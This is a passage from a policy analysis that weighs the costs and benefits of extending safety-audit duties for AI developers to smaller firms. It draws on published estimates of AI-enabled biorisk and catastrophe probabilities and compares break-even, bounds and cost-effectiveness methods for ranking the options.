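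Most of the increase in the required reduction comes from the delay in benefits. Even with no discounting, the required reduction doubles from 0.9 to 1.8 points, because firms pay for ten years and get five years of benefits. The agency would do better to adopt B now and move to C in year six. Cordes suggested a default discount rate of 3%, with alternatives of 2% and 4% or 5%, which would change the result even less. OMB's annual update, *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026), states that its rates don't apply to regulatory analysis.

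### Published estimates of the risk and the benefits

Nobody seems to have published a cost-benefit comparison of compute cutoffs in 2025 or 2026. The closest work estimates some of the inputs.

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk of an epidemic started by one person or a very small group. He multiplied the number of people able to make a virus by the fraction who would try and the chance that an attack would spread.

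Two other papers model the economics of much larger disasters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race between three companies. In one scenario, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates how much of GDP society should be willing to give up to reduce that risk.

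| Source | Harm | Starting probability | With more capable AI | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Epidemic killing over 100,000 people | 0.3% a year | 1.25% a year | 0.4% a year |
| Righetti | Epidemic killing about 2.5 million people | 0.15% a year | 1.0% a year | – |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | Catastrophe during an 18-month takeoff | – | 75% in total | 40% in total |
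| Jones | Death of any given person | – | 1% over two decades | Depends on how well the spending works |

The probabilities differ so much partly because they refer to different events. They also rest on different kinds of evidence. The 75% and 40% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* presents them as a scenario, with 25% as a lower starting point. Righetti based his figures on historical cases and expert interviews, but his 90% range for the 1.0% estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five forecasters who reviewed his model gave a lower median of 0.6%.

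Almost any of these inputs would justify the cost of all three options. Jones values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of his scenarios, society should spend at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk, which for the United States is about $300 billion, or 2,000 times the cost of option C. But his results vary widely. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports that the best level of spending in his simulations is just over 8% of GDP, but zero in about a third of scenarios.

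The Forecasting Research Institute's figures are the most useful here because they cover both the risk and the effect of safeguards. The safeguards lower the yearly probability of an event that kills 100,000 people by 0.85 percentage points. At $10 million a life, those deaths would be a loss of $1 trillion, so the reduction is worth $8.5 billion a year. But the 2003 Circular counts only effects on Americans in the main total. If deaths are spread in proportion to population, about 4% are American, and the benefit falls to $340 million a year, which is still more than twice the cost of C.

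To choose between the options, the agency would also need to know which firms the $340 million comes from. If it is split equally among 30 firms, each accounts for about $11 million, and covering the followers is clearly worthwhile. If 90% comes from the five largest, the other 25 firms account for less than $1.4 million each, and neither B nor C is worth its extra cost. The experts estimated the risk only for the world as a whole, so their answers are consistent with either split.

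Some of the reduction is also unrelated to the three options, because the safeguards combined protection against jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its rules) with a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

### Why break-even figures can't rank the options

The steps to B and C both need a reduction of 0.05 points per added firm. The total is 0.35 points for B and 0.9 for C only because B adds seven firms and C adds 18, so the smaller total is not in itself a reason to prefer B.

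In the case with careless followers, moving from B to C lowers the yearly risk by 1.62 points, well above the 0.9 needed to break even. In the frontier case, it lowers the risk by only 0.27 points. The break-even figure is the same in both cases, so it doesn't help someone who is unsure which case is closer to the truth decide whether C is better than B.

RAND researchers took a similar approach to a broader question in October 2025, when they examined what would have to be true for various measures against AI risk to justify their costs. Stating these conditions exposes assumptions that other people can then dispute. For example, an official who supports C has to believe that the average follower's yearly probability of causing a $10 billion catastrophe, multiplied by the share the duty prevents, is more than one in 2,000.

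### Ranking the options without agreed probabilities

An agency could ask experts for the missing numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which each expert gives a best guess and a confidence interval for each quantity. The procedure includes steps to reduce overconfidence. The agency could use it to ask separately about the largest firms, the middle group and the followers, including how much of the risk an audit would prevent at each.

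The experts' answers would be better than numbers an official made up, but the agency should treat them with caution. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Experts can check their judgement about cyberattacks against decades of incidents, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that there is no such record for biological attacks, because almost nobody has attempted a sophisticated modern one. Even for cyberattacks, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a September 2026 workshop report, treats it as an open question whether skilled forecasters can usefully estimate how much a model's abilities would help with a particular step of an attack.

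Experts may also doubt that the duties work. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 American experts in early 2025. The experts rated mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards among the least promising of 11 kinds of measure, and preferred voluntary standards and rewards for finding and disclosing risks. These ratings are a reason to test a low value for the share of risk the duty prevents, but they don't measure that share, because the experts were also judging whether each measure was desirable and feasible.

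An agency can use bounds instead of a single estimate. Suppose experts agree only that a follower's yearly probability of causing a catastrophe is between 0.02% and 0.4%, and that the duty would prevent between 10% and 40% of that risk. Covering a firm then reduces the yearly probability by between 0.002 and 0.16 percentage points. If a catastrophe would cause a $1 billion loss, the reduction must be at least 0.5 points to justify covering the firm, so C fails even on the most favourable numbers. If the loss is $1 trillion, the reduction need only be 0.0005 points, so C passes even on the least favourable numbers. At $10 billion or $100 billion, the required reduction falls within the bounds, so better evidence could change the agency's decision.

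The other reply is to rank the steps by cost-effectiveness, which doesn't require a dollar value for the loss. The table shows how much each $10 million spent reduces yearly risk in the two invented cases.

| Step | Careless followers | Risk at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| No rule to A | 0.16 points | 0.60 points |
| A to B | 0.16 points | 0.12 points |
| B to C | 0.18 points | 0.03 points |

For this ranking, the agency only needs to know the groups' relative risk. Experts might agree that followers are about half as risky as leaders even if their estimates of the leaders' risk differ by a factor of 100.

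*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work to defend this approach. When a possible harm is catastrophic and nobody can put a probability on it, Sunstein accepts a large margin of safety and asks regulators to choose the least costly way of achieving it. By contrast, the legal scholar John McGinnis sees an "overwhelming case" on cost-benefit grounds against regulating AI for existential risk now, because regulation would slow progress that brings extraordinary benefits.

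Cost-effectiveness analysis can't settle that dispute, because it compares ways of reducing a risk without establishing how much reduction is worth buying. In the frontier case, the step to C ranks last, reducing risk by 0.03 percentage points for $10 million. That reduction is worth $3 million if a catastrophe costs $10 billion, but $30 million if it costs $100 billion, so whether the step is justified depends on the estimated cost of a catastrophe.
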